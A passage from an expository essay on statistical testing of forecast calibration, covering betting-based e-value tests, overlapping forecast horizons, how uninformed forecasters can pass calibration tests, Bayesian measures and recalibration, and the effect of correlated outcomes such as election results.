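Not knowing the true frequency therefore adds about 60% to the average wait in the first case and about 45% in the second. The extra wait depends on the size of the error. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the tester doesn't know how small the gap is, the average wait must grow slightly faster than 1/*D* as the gap shrinks. Detecting a gap half as large then takes somewhat more than four times as many outcomes.

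A tester who knows that the record will end at 78 outcomes, and has no reason to look earlier, should use the ordinary test. The bet is better for records with no natural end. If an ordinary test doesn't show miscalibration at 78 outcomes, the tester can't simply collect 50 more and test again, but a bettor can keep betting with the money left.

Bets at different stated probabilities are also easy to combine, because the tester multiplies their payoffs together. A tester who knew the true frequency at each of the five stated probabilities would need about 149 outcomes on average to detect the overconfident forecaster from the whole-record tests. Spiegelhalter's test, one-sided at the 5% level, needs about 164 for 80% power.

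### The most that one event can prove

The largest stake on an event is 1/*p*, which puts the tester's whole wealth on it. If the event happens, wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{1}{p}(1-p) = \frac{1}{p},$$

and if it doesn't, the tester is left with nothing. So an event forecast at 10% can multiply wealth by at most 10, and can't convict a forecaster by itself at the 5% level. An event forecast at 5% is just enough.

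A tester would rarely want to stake everything, because a single non-event would end the test. If the forecast is 1% and the tester bets as if the true frequency were 20%, an event multiplies wealth by 20 instead of the possible 100, and a non-event reduces it by 19%. An event after two non-events would leave the tester with about 13 times the starting wealth.

In the other direction, a non-event can multiply wealth by at most 1/(1 − *p*), or about 1.01 for a 1% forecast. Even the best betting strategy therefore needs 299 non-events in a row to reach 20, the same number as the binomial test.

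### Trials on simulated and real records

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) applies the method to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, where the forecaster gives a probability for every range of values. The tester records each outcome's percentile in its forecast distribution. If the forecaster is calibrated, the percentiles are spread evenly. The tester bets on some uneven pattern and re-estimates it from past outcomes before each new one.

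Arnold and colleagues simulated outcomes from a standard normal distribution and forecasts that had the mean wrong by up to half a standard deviation, the variance wrong by up to 50%, or both. For each combination they ran 5,000 records of 360 independent outcomes, with a false-conviction rate of 5%. The bets had about as much power overall as established tests that look only once. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check for evenness, was better at detecting a wrong mean, and the bets were better at detecting a wrong variance. The overall result depended on convicting as soon as wealth reached 20. When they counted only the final wealth, the bets had less power than the standard tests.

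They then tested about five years of daily forecasts for 22 German weather stations. At Schwerin, the one-day wind forecasts looked nearly calibrated over the whole period, and the tester's wealth ended close to zero, but it had been above 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts had been wrong in one direction until then and in the opposite direction afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the full record, and the tester lost money by continuing to bet on the old error. The rejection of calibration at the end of 2011 is still valid, because if the forecaster were calibrated, wealth would reach 10 million in at most one in 10 million records. After allowing for the 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, the p-value is still only about 0.00002.

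Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found the same pattern in economics. They compared nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and declared a model miscalibrated if wealth reached 100, which limits the false-alarm rate to 1%. For one model's one-month forecasts for the euro area, wealth stayed near 1 until late 2022, when inflation was far outside its usual range. Wealth then rose to around 10 million because the model's forecast ranges had become too narrow. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all months together gave a p-value of 0.815. For the United States, the same model's forecasts were too cautious in the 1990s and overconfident in the early 2000s. Wealth reached about 10,000, while the full-sample p-value was 0.97.

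The bets didn't always do better than the full-sample test. Another model's one-month forecasts for the euro area failed that test with a p-value of 0.004, but the wealth from betting against them climbed to about 100 early on, then fell and spent most of the period below 1. A tester who learns from the past does badly when the forecaster's errors keep changing.

The safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test uses the same bets but avoids grouping the forecasts. Henzi and colleagues split the record, as Delong and Wüthrich do, and use one half to choose the bets for the other. They repeat this for many random splits and average the results. This version needs the complete record, so a tester can't use it to monitor outcomes as they arrive.

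It is also very cautious. In simulations with 1,000 records at each of several sizes, from 1,024 to 8,192 independent outcomes, it wrongly rejected calibration at most 1% of the time, although the permitted rate was 5%. Henzi and colleagues found that it reliably detects slight errors with more than 2,000 outcomes but has less power than the ordinary test. Much of the loss of power comes from having to estimate the alternative. When they gave the test the true frequencies, its power was comparable to the ordinary test's.

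"A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test" applies its method to predictions of credit-card default in Taiwan, using 6,000 customers to test them. The original model gave an e-value of about 7 × 10²⁸. After a correction to the probabilities, the e-value fell to 20.04, just above the 20 needed to reject calibration at the 5% level. For those corrected predictions, 80 reasonable ways of grouping the data gave ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow p-values from practically 0 to 0.91, so a tester could have reached either conclusion by choosing the grouping. The safe test's result also varied somewhat, with e-values between about 16 and 27 for different random splits.

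Some monitoring tools detect only certain kinds of miscalibration. Farran's method looks for *changes* in calibration, so a forecaster who always says 10% when the truth is 20% would never set it off. To allow for a change at any time, it starts a new bet at every outcome, with a smaller share of the money each time. The bet that starts at the hundredth outcome gets 1/10,100 of the total, so it has to grow 202,000-fold to reach significance at the 5% level by itself. With stakes chosen for a forecast of 10% and a true rate of 20%, that would take about 275 outcomes instead of 67. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit models that takes each month's number of defaults as given and bets only on which loans default. It can detect risk estimates that are too extreme or not extreme enough, but not a general rise in defaults.

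### Forecasts whose horizons overlap

Ville's inequality assumes that each bet is settled before the tester places the next one. This holds for daily forecasts of the next day, but not for monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead, where 11 earlier forecasts are still unresolved when the forecaster makes a new one.

In an extreme case, a forecaster makes five forecasts of 10% before any outcome is known, and all five turn out to depend on the same event. A tester bets on 20% each time, so each success doubles the tester's wealth. If the event happens, wealth grows from 1 to 2⁵ = 32, and the tester declares the forecaster miscalibrated. For a calibrated forecaster, this happens 10% of the time, twice the permitted rate, and expected wealth is about 3.7 instead of 1.

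Arnold and colleagues divide the forecasts into separate accounts. If forecasts are made every day for three days ahead, the first account covers days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second covers days 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third covers days 3, 6, 9 and so on. Each bet in an account is settled before the next begins. The average of the accounts is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance, even though the accounts depend on one another.

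It is not automatically safe to stop when the average looks high, because some of the open forecasts may already be partly decided. Arnold and colleagues give three ways to deal with this:

- The tester can decide to stop, but then wait for the open forecasts to resolve and count them too.
- The tester can mark wealth down as if the open bets will go as badly as possible. This is safe, but can destroy most of the power.
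- The tester can average the highest wealth each account has reached, and raise the bar for conviction by a factor of *e* ln *h*, where *h* is the number of accounts. For a 5% false-conviction rate, the bar rises from 20 to about 60 with three accounts and to about 135 with 12.

The higher threshold matters less than splitting the record. In Grob and colleagues' euro-area data, 175 monthly forecasts split among 12 accounts leave about 14 outcomes in each, hardly enough to learn what to bet on. In the weather data, miscalibration took much longer to detect in forecasts made further ahead. Against the uncorrected wind forecasts for Heligoland, wealth first passed 100 million after about 25 daily outcomes for one-day forecasts, 416 for two-day forecasts and 1,428 for three-day forecasts. Part of this difference may be due to the forecasts rather than the splitting, since they can be miscalibrated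 in different ways at different ranges.

Splitting works only if the tester knows which forecasts overlap. Questions on a forecasting site open and close at irregular times, so the tester may need a separate account for each group of questions that were open together. If 50 questions all open in January and close in December, the tester can't use the outcome of one to set the bet on another. The questions can still share one account if their outcomes are independent.

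### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the individual events. The easiest way is to state the long-run frequency every time, but this requires knowing the frequency and fails if it changes. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses probabilities partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even one that an opponent designs to make the forecaster look miscalibrated.

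The forecaster needs to randomise. An opponent who knows the forecaster's fixed rule can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so that every forecast is badly wrong. The forecaster can prevent this by tossing a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, as long as the opponent doesn't see the result before choosing the outcome. The forecaster also tallies how often events have happened at each probability on a grid. If they have happened too often at one probability and too rarely at the next one up, the forecaster randomises between the two in proportions that cancel the errors.

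Sergiu Hart found a short argument for why such a method must exist. He treats the record as a game against an opponent who wants the calibration error to be large. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomness in it, could calculate the true probability of each event and state that, rounded to the grid. The minimax theorem for two-player games implies that the forecaster can do equally well without knowing the opponent's strategy, by using one randomised strategy against every opponent.

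In the standard versions of this guarantee, the average gap between forecast and frequency shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of outcomes, so guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points takes on the order of 1,000 outcomes. Most human forecasters have much shorter records, and they would struggle to justify forecasts chosen at random. They could more realistically pass a calibration test by stating the usual frequency.

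A better calibration test doesn't remove the problem. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that if a test of a finite record reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can pass it too. By randomising the forecasts, the ignorant forecaster can pass with about the same probability as the informed one, whatever the outcomes.

The forecaster may not even need to randomise to pass the betting test. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer showed this in 2005 for the case where the tester's stake changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the forecaster can work out what stake the tester would choose at each *p*. If the stake is zero at some *p*, the forecaster announces that *p* and the tester wins nothing. If the stake is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 100%, and the tester can't gain because *y* − 1 is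 never above zero. If the stake is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0%, and again the tester can't gain. The tester's wealth therefore never rises above $1, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the events.

Later work found ways to limit this manipulation. In 2006 Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed that a test can resist manipulation if the forecaster must state probabilities for every possible future at the start and the record is infinite, but real records are finite. Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed in 2009 that fooling some tests, though possible in principle, would take an unrealistic amount of computation. The most practical result came from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein in 2008. They showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a tester who compares their forecasts can usually tell which one it is, unless the forecasts are nearly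 the same.

Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything, or that the tester bet on the right error. To compare the forecaster with a rival, the tester can bet using the rival's probability as *q*. Suppose half of all events happen and a forecaster always says 50%. Tests based on frequencies alone will almost never find this forecaster miscalibrated. A rival says 80% for half of the events and 20% for the rest, and is calibrated. Betting on the rival's probabilities multiplies the tester's wealth by 1.6 four times out of five and by 0.4 otherwise, so it reaches 20 after about 16 independent outcomes on average. This shows that the forecaster, although calibrated, isn't cross-calibrated with the rival.

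## Bayesian measures of miscalibration

Neither a p-value nor a bettor's wealth gives the probability that a forecaster is miscalibrated. To calculate that, the tester needs a prior, which has two parts: how likely miscalibration seemed before the record began, and how large the error would probably be if there was one. The record then updates the first part through Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{miscalibrated} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{calibrated} \mid \text{record})} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \frac{P(\text{miscalibrated})}{P(\text{calibrated})}$$

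The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the record is if the forecaster is miscalibrated than if the forecaster is calibrated.

### Ten forecasts at 10%, again

Suppose a forecaster gives *n* independent events the same probability *p*, and *k* of them happen. If the forecaster is calibrated, the true frequency is exactly *p*. If not, it could be anything, so the tester spreads belief over the possible frequencies, usually with a Beta distribution. This has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and behaves roughly as if the tester had already seen *a* events and *b* non-events. The Bayes factor is

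$$BF = \frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,b)\;p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}, \qquad B(a,b)=\int_0^1 q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}\,dq.$$

With *a* = *b* = 1, every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, so every count from 0 to 10 events has the same probability, 1/11, or 0.091. A calibrated forecaster would see exactly three events with probability 0.057, so three events give a Bayes factor of 0.091/0.057, or about 1.6. Four events give a Bayes factor of about 8.

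| Events in ten | One-sided p-value | Bayes factor for miscalibration | Chance of miscalibration, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.23 | 3% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.47 | 5% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.070 | 1.6 | 15% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 8.1 | 48% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 61 | 87% | 98% |

Three events give a p-value just above 5% and a Bayes factor below 3.2, which is barely worth mentioning on a common scale used in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026). Four events would be enough to reject calibration at the 5% level, but a tester who initially saw a 10% chance of miscalibration should still think it slightly more likely than not that the forecaster is calibrated.

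The same work recommends testing whether a forecaster is acceptably close to calibrated, since that is what most users need to know. If any true frequency from 5% to 15% counts as close enough, and the prior is still uniform, the Bayes factors for three and four events fall only slightly, to 1.5 and 6.9.

Because calibration fixes the probability of every possible record here, the Bayes factor is also an e-value, and the tester can check it as outcomes arrive. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that the posterior odds keep their meaning under any stopping rule, as long as the prior doesn't depend on that rule.

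### How much the prior decides

The uniform prior is implausible for a real forecaster because it makes a true frequency above 50% as likely as one below it, and few people who say 10% are that far off. The next table shows results for the same ten outcomes under other priors.

| Belief about the true frequency, if the forecaster is miscalibrated | Bayes factor, three events | Bayes factor, four events | Chance of miscalibration after four events, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
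|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.6 | 8.1 | 48% | 89% |
| Average 30% (*a* = 3, *b* = 7) | 3.2 | 13 | 60% | 93% |
| Average 10%, widely spread (*a* = 1, *b* = 9) | 1.2 | 2.9 | 24% | 74% |
| Average 10%, mostly from 5% to 16% (*a* = 10, *b* = 90) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 13% | 57% |
| Exactly the frequency observed | 4.6 | 22 | 71% | 96% |

A prior concentrated near 10% gives low Bayes factors because it assumes that a miscalibrated forecaster is only slightly wrong. Four events in ten are then nearly as unlikely for a miscalibrated forecaster as for a calibrated one.

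Critics of Bayesian tests object that with a short record, the prior determines the result. This is largely true for ten outcomes. If four of the ten events happen, the probability of miscalibration can be anywhere from 13% to 96% depending on the prior, and a tester could reasonably defend most of that range. The problem is worse with fewer outcomes, and worst for estimates of AI catastrophe.

A significance test and a Bayesian analysis can disagree even when there are many outcomes. Suppose 120 of 1,000 independent events forecast at 10% happen. A two-sided binomial test rejects calibration at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.044. With a uniform prior, the same record favours calibration by nearly five to one, because the prior puts most of its probability on frequencies that 1,000 outcomes rule out. With a prior concentrated near 10%, the record favours miscalibration by almost two to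 one. Statisticians call this kind of conflict between a test and a Bayesian analysis Lindley's paradox. It is less puzzling given that a true frequency of about 12% would be a small error, and the uniform prior gives small errors less probability than the concentrated prior does.

One reply is to report the result for a range of priors and see which conclusions hold for all of them. The last row of the second table gives the highest Bayes factor any prior can produce, because it assumes the frequency that best fits the record. Three events in ten can multiply the odds of miscalibration by at most 4.6. A tester who starts at even odds therefore can't get above an 82% probability of miscalibration, whatever prior they use for the frequency.

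Testers can often base the prior on what they know about similar forecasters. If the ten forecasts are a person's 90% ranges, earlier tests of ordinary people suggest a miss rate of around 50%. Suppose the tester represents this with a beta prior on the miss rate of miscalibrated people, with *a* = *b* = 5, and also thinks that 90% of untrained people are miscalibrated. Three misses in ten then raise the probability that this person is miscalibrated from 90% to 95%. This is a sensible estimate, but nearly all of it comes from how other people performed. The person being judged could fairly object to that, so there is reason to be careful about using such a prior to support an accusation.

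### A shift and a slope

When a record contains forecasts of different probabilities, the tester needs a prior on the pattern of errors across them. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use the straight line in log-odds from Cox's test to test forecasts and to correct them. Machine-learning researchers call the correction Platt scaling. Guthrie and Franck write the line's intercept, or shift, as ln δ and its slope as γ, so a calibrated forecaster has δ = γ = 1.

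Instead of choosing a prior for δ and γ, Guthrie and Franck approximate the Bayes factor with the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for fitting extra parameters. With two fitted parameters it comes to

$$BF \approx \frac{1}{n}\times\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{best-fitting } \delta,\gamma)}{P(\text{record} \mid \delta=\gamma=1)}.$$

They tested it on the 868 regular-season games of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season, using the home team's chance of winning as published by the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. They also invented a forecaster who drew probabilities at random from the same range, 26% to 77%. Starting from a 50% prior probability that each forecaster was calibrated, the posterior probability was 99.0% for FiveThirtyEight and practically zero for the random forecaster.

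*Using BRcal to Assess and Embolden Probability Forecasts* (2024), a CRAN guide to the software for this method, applies both the Bayesian test and the ordinary likelihood-ratio test to FiveThirtyEight's record. The Bayes factor for miscalibration is 0.0097, so even a tester who began 80% sure of miscalibration would end up 96% sure of calibration. The likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of 0.118, which merely fails to reject calibration.

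The 99% looks much more reassuring than the p-value, mostly because of the penalty. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.40, which turns a forecast of 70% into 76%, and it makes the record 8.4 times more probable than FiveThirtyEight's own forecasts do. The penalty divides that ratio by 868, which turns it into strong evidence for calibration. This amounts to using a very vague prior, with about as much information as one outcome. A tester who expected only modest errors would get a lower probability of calibration.

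In large samples, the approximation has a simple relation to the p-value of the likelihood-ratio test for shift and slope:

$$BF \approx \frac{1}{n \times \text{p-value}}$$

With 868 outcomes and even prior odds, miscalibration becomes the more likely explanation only when the p-value falls below 1/868. For the overconfident forecaster from the whole-record tests, an 80% chance of getting this Bayes factor above 1 takes roughly 420 independent outcomes, compared with 230 for Cox's joint test at the 5% level. But this stricter threshold wrongly flags a calibrated forecaster only about 0.2% of the time.

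The formula also limits the probability of calibration that a short record can support. Even a perfect fit gives a Bayes factor of 1/*n*, so starting from even odds, the probability can't exceed *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 97% for 30 outcomes. Guthrie and Franck simulated 100 records at each of five sizes from 30 to 5,000 outcomes. The method usually detected forecasters who were too bold, too timid or biased once the record was long enough, but in short records it often failed to detect timid forecasters who had little information.

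### Making forecasts bolder

FiveThirtyEight's slope of 1.40 suggests that its forecasts were not extreme enough. Boldness-recalibration, which Guthrie and Franck built on this test, lets a user spread forecasts further. The user chooses the lowest acceptable probability of calibration, and the software finds the shift and slope that spread the forecasts as widely as that limit allows. At 95%, FiveThirtyEight's hockey forecasts would range from 10% to 91%, while the random forecaster's would have to narrow to between 43% and 64%.

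That 95% shouldn't be assumed to hold next season, because the software picks the shift and slope using the same outcomes it then uses to calculate the probability. By the relation above, a 95% probability of calibration over 868 games corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so if the stretched forecasts had been published before the season, the ordinary test would have rejected calibration at the 5% level.

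Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *BRcal*, apply the method to a much clearer failure. A model based on pre-recession data from 2005 gave 5,000 property transactions in 2010 an average foreclosure risk of 38%, but about 80% ended in foreclosure. The probability of calibration was zero to every digit the software printed. After correction, the average forecast was 80% and the probability of calibration was 99.98%, the maximum possible with 5,000 outcomes. The fitted correction reaches that maximum automatically, so the figure is not evidence that the corrected model would work in 2011.

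### Pooling forecasters

A forecaster with ten outcomes has too short a record for a reliable slope. A hierarchical model helps by treating each forecaster's slope as a draw from a population of slopes, and estimating the population from everyone's records. If the forecaster's own fitted slope is $\hat b$ with standard error *s*, and slopes in the population average $\bar b$ with standard deviation τ, the pooled estimate is roughly

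$$w\,\hat b + (1-w)\,\bar b, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

A short record has a large *s*, so the estimate stays near the population average. As outcomes accumulate, *w* approaches 1 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the forecaster's own record.

*Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* gives each person their own correction in this way before combining forecasts. In its data, 1,401 volunteers forecast world events, and 176 questions had resolved. Volunteers who had answered only one question got corrections close to the group's. The best hierarchical version had a Brier score 28.2% lower than a simple average of everyone's forecasts, but using a single correction for everyone lowered the score by 26.7%, so most of the gain came from correcting for errors that people make in general.

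Similar models exist for forecasts of quantities. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a Bayesian correction for experts whose stated distributions are too narrow. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) lets each expert's bias depend on the size of the quantity, so the model can represent an expert who, for example, overestimates small values and underestimates large ones.

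Pooling also works across types of question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, corrected an AI forecasting system on questions from nine sources, using one slope for all and a separate shift for each. A penalty on large shifts, which works like a prior centred on zero, kept the corrections for sources with few outcomes close to the rest. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, pooling raised the score by 0.98 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary shift and slope. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no overall gain distinguishable from chance. These results may overstate the benefit of the correction, because forecasts of one question at different dates could appear in both the fitting and the testing data.

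### Correcting a forecaster without convicting

A person who has to act on the forecaster's next probability can average over both possibilities without deciding whether the forecaster is miscalibrated. For the tester who initially gave miscalibration a 10% chance and then saw four events in ten, the chance that the forecaster is calibrated is now 52%. In that case, the next event forecast at 10% has a 10% chance of happening. If the forecaster is miscalibrated, which has a 48% chance, the best estimate under the uniform prior is 5/12, or 42%. The probability to act on is the weighted average, 25%.

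It is often simpler to skip the two hypotheses and put a single Beta prior on the true frequency. After *k* events in *n* outcomes, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

Suppose a forecaster repeatedly gives events a 10% chance, and exactly 20% of them happen. The table shows the probability each of three users would substitute for the forecaster's next 10%, along with the p-value of a two-sided binomial test. All figures assume independent outcomes.

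| Record | p-value | Uniform prior (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | Similar forecasters average 15% (*a* = 3, *b* = 17) | Strong trust in the forecaster (*a* = 10, *b* = 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 10 | 0.53 | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| 8 events in 40 | 0.084 | 21% | 18% | 13% |
| 40 events in 200 | 0.00003 | 20% | 20% | 17% |

The test doesn't show miscalibration after 10 or 40 outcomes, but by then the second user's estimate is already within a few points of the truth. The first user overreacts to 10 outcomes, and the third is slow to adjust even with 200.

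The same approach works for mixed probabilities. Suppose slopes among similar forecasters average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the overconfident forecaster's own record keeps showing a slope of 0.65. By the pooling formula, the forecaster's record gets a weight of about 0.2 after 10 outcomes, 0.5 after 40 and 0.8 after 200. The user should then read the forecaster's next 90% as about 89%, 86% and 83%. (Such events really happen 80% of the time.)

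Correcting a forecaster's probabilities can therefore improve them long before there are enough outcomes to show reliably that the forecaster is miscalibrated. By the usual large-sample approximation, fitting a shift and a slope with no prior begins to improve this forecaster's probabilities, on average, after about 50 outcomes, whereas reliably showing miscalibration takes 230. With a good prior, the improvement begins after fewer outcomes. When the forecaster's errors are small, though, correction may help little. By the same approximation, FiveThirtyEight's fitted correction would barely improve its forecasts of new games, even when fitted to 868 outcomes.

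A correction borrowed from other forecasters can also make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed slope of √3 from earlier work, on the theory that language models keep their forecasts too close to 50%. This correction made the Brier score 1.68% worse. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found that the best shift and slope for its AI forecasts differed substantially between two sets of questions. On the second set, a fixed rule that pulled forecasts towards 30% scored 0.2006 without being tuned to those questions, while a shift and slope fitted to other questions from the same set scored worse, at 0.2069. These results favour weak corrections and wide priors, at least for AI systems.

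Some developers reduce the risk of correcting on too few outcomes by waiting. The correction in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) leaves probabilities unchanged until 150 outcomes have resolved, then applies the fitted shift and slope in full. This is safe, but a prior whose influence declined gradually would let the correction use the first 149 outcomes as they resolved.

Whether to correct a forecaster's probabilities before a test shows miscalibration depends on the losses from each kind of error. Suppose insurance against a loss of $100 costs $15. A user who acts on the forecaster's 10% won't buy it, while one who has corrected it to 17% will. If the true risk is 20%, not buying loses $5 on average, and if the true risk is 10%, buying loses $5 on average. The two mistakes are equally bad, so there is no reason to presume that the forecaster is right until a test shows otherwise.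 The user should act on the best estimate and can revise it after every outcome.

Dismissing a forecaster, withdrawing a model or publishing an accusation requires stronger evidence, because these actions are hard to undo and a mistake harms someone else. If wrongly finding a forecaster miscalibrated does harm *F* and missing real miscalibration does harm *M*, the tester should act only when the probability of miscalibration exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the first error is 19 times as bad as the second, that threshold is 95%. When four of ten events forecast at 10% occur, even prior odds and a uniform prior on the true frequency give an 89% probability of miscalibration. That is too low to justify dismissing the forecaster, but more than high enough to stop taking their next 10% forecast at face value.

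## Correlated and selected questions: the effective number of outcomes

Suppose that two months before an American election, a forecaster answers 100 questions about government policy in the following year. Each event has an 80% chance of happening if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does, and the two parties are equally likely to win. The forecaster correctly gives every event a 50% chance. But depending on who wins, either about 80 of the events will happen or about 20 will. A two-sided binomial test at the 5% level rejects calibration if 61 or more happen or if 39 or fewer do, so it will almost always reject this forecaster's calibration even though the forecasts are calibrated.

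The test goes wrong because it assumes that outcomes are independent, and these 100 mostly repeat the result of one election. Nearly every sample size given so far relies on the same assumption.

### What correlated outcomes are worth

Take *N* outcomes that each have variance σ², and suppose every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of their average:

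$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

An average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent outcomes would have variance $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of outcomes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho} \le \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The limit of 1/ρ holds for any positive correlation, because *N*ρ is never more than 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ.

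| Questions | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 4.98 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.2, then, the questions are equivalent to at most five independent ones, however many there are. In the policy example the correlation is 0.36, so the 100 questions are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones.

Correlations too small to notice can greatly increase the number of questions needed. If two events each have a 10% chance and their correlation is 0.01, learning that one happened raises the chance of the other only to 10.9%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula for the effective number of outcomes and finds that it takes $n_0(1-\rho)/(1-n_0\rho)$ correlated observations to match $n_0$ independent ones. This number grows without limit as $n_0\rho$ approaches 1. Detecting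 that events given a 10% chance actually have a 20% chance takes 94 independent outcomes, for 80% power in an exact two-sided test at the 5% level. Matching those 94 takes about 1,550 questions if the correlation is 0.01, and no number is enough if it is 0.011.

Correlation reduces the effective number of outcomes much less when the questions fall into separate groups and are correlated only within each group. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they sample several households from one village. For groups of *b* members with correlation ρ, Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* gives the factor by which clustering inflates the variance as 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 questions in 20 unrelated groups of five are equivalent to 56 independent ones, compared with 4.8 if all 100 are correlated with each other.

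When groups of correlated outcomes differ in size, using their average size overstates the effective number of outcomes. Kalton and colleagues give an example with groups of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 and a correlation of 0.05. Using the average size of 20 gives an effective number of 51 for the 100 members, but the correct number is 44 because the large groups count for more. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, each underlying rule generates about 45 questions, with a correlation of about 0.9 between them. The whole benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions, so the margin of error on a score of 75% is 7.5 percentage points. Treating all the questions as independent would give 1.2.

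For calibration, the relevant correlation is between the forecaster's errors, *y* − *p*, and it depends on what the forecaster knew. If the forecaster in the policy example waits until after the election to say 80% or 20%, the forecasts already account for the shared cause, and the remaining errors may well be independent.

Outcomes can also be negatively correlated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of 100 cardinals, exactly one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance needs no skill to match the outcomes perfectly, because exactly one in 100 is certain to be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Paleka and colleagues call this forecaster's calibration much worse, since one in five of the favourites won.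 But one event in five forecasts of 10% is unremarkable, and no sensible test would find this forecaster miscalibrated.

### How many presidential elections?

American presidential elections produce 51 results at a time, counting the District of Columbia, but only every four years. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it would take to learn from these results which forecasters are good.

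They first compared a forecaster who calls each winner correctly with a fixed probability to a pundit who tosses a coin. They assumed that the elections are independent and that the forecaster's calls are independent of the pundit's. After one election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied.

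| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections until 95% likely to be ahead of the coin | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

These figures measure how long it takes before a better forecaster reliably has the better record. Grimmer and colleagues describe them in terms of conventional levels of statistical significance, but the 95% isn't a significance level, because the criterion doesn't limit how often an unskilled forecaster gets ahead. A lead of one call is enough. If two pundits both toss coins for 24 elections, each has a 44% chance of finishing ahead.

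The comparison also doesn't use the stated probabilities, so it can't test calibration. Suppose two forecasters each pick the right winner 75% of the time, but one always says 75% and the other always says 99%. Both do equally well against the coin. The first is calibrated, but the second is overconfident, and a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect that after 11 independent elections.

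Grimmer and colleagues' second comparison uses probabilities. They assume that the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. An "oracle" always forecasts 89%, and a rival always forecasts a lower figure. They call this a comparison of calibration, but they compare Brier scores, which also reward discrimination. The distinction matters little here because every election has the same chance and each forecaster repeats one number, so the rival's extra Brier score comes entirely from miscalibration.

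The last column of this table gives the approximate number of elections required for a two-sided calibration test at the 5% level to detect the rival's miscalibration with 80% power. Both columns assume that elections are independent.

| Rival always says | Oracle 95% likely to have the better Brier score | Calibration test convicts the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 elections | 12 elections |
| 65% | 18 | 26 |
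| 75% | 51 | 65 |
| 85% | 647 | 600 |

The numbers in the two columns are similar in size but measure different things. The test can be run on the rival alone and rarely classifies a calibrated forecaster as miscalibrated, whereas the comparison needs an oracle.

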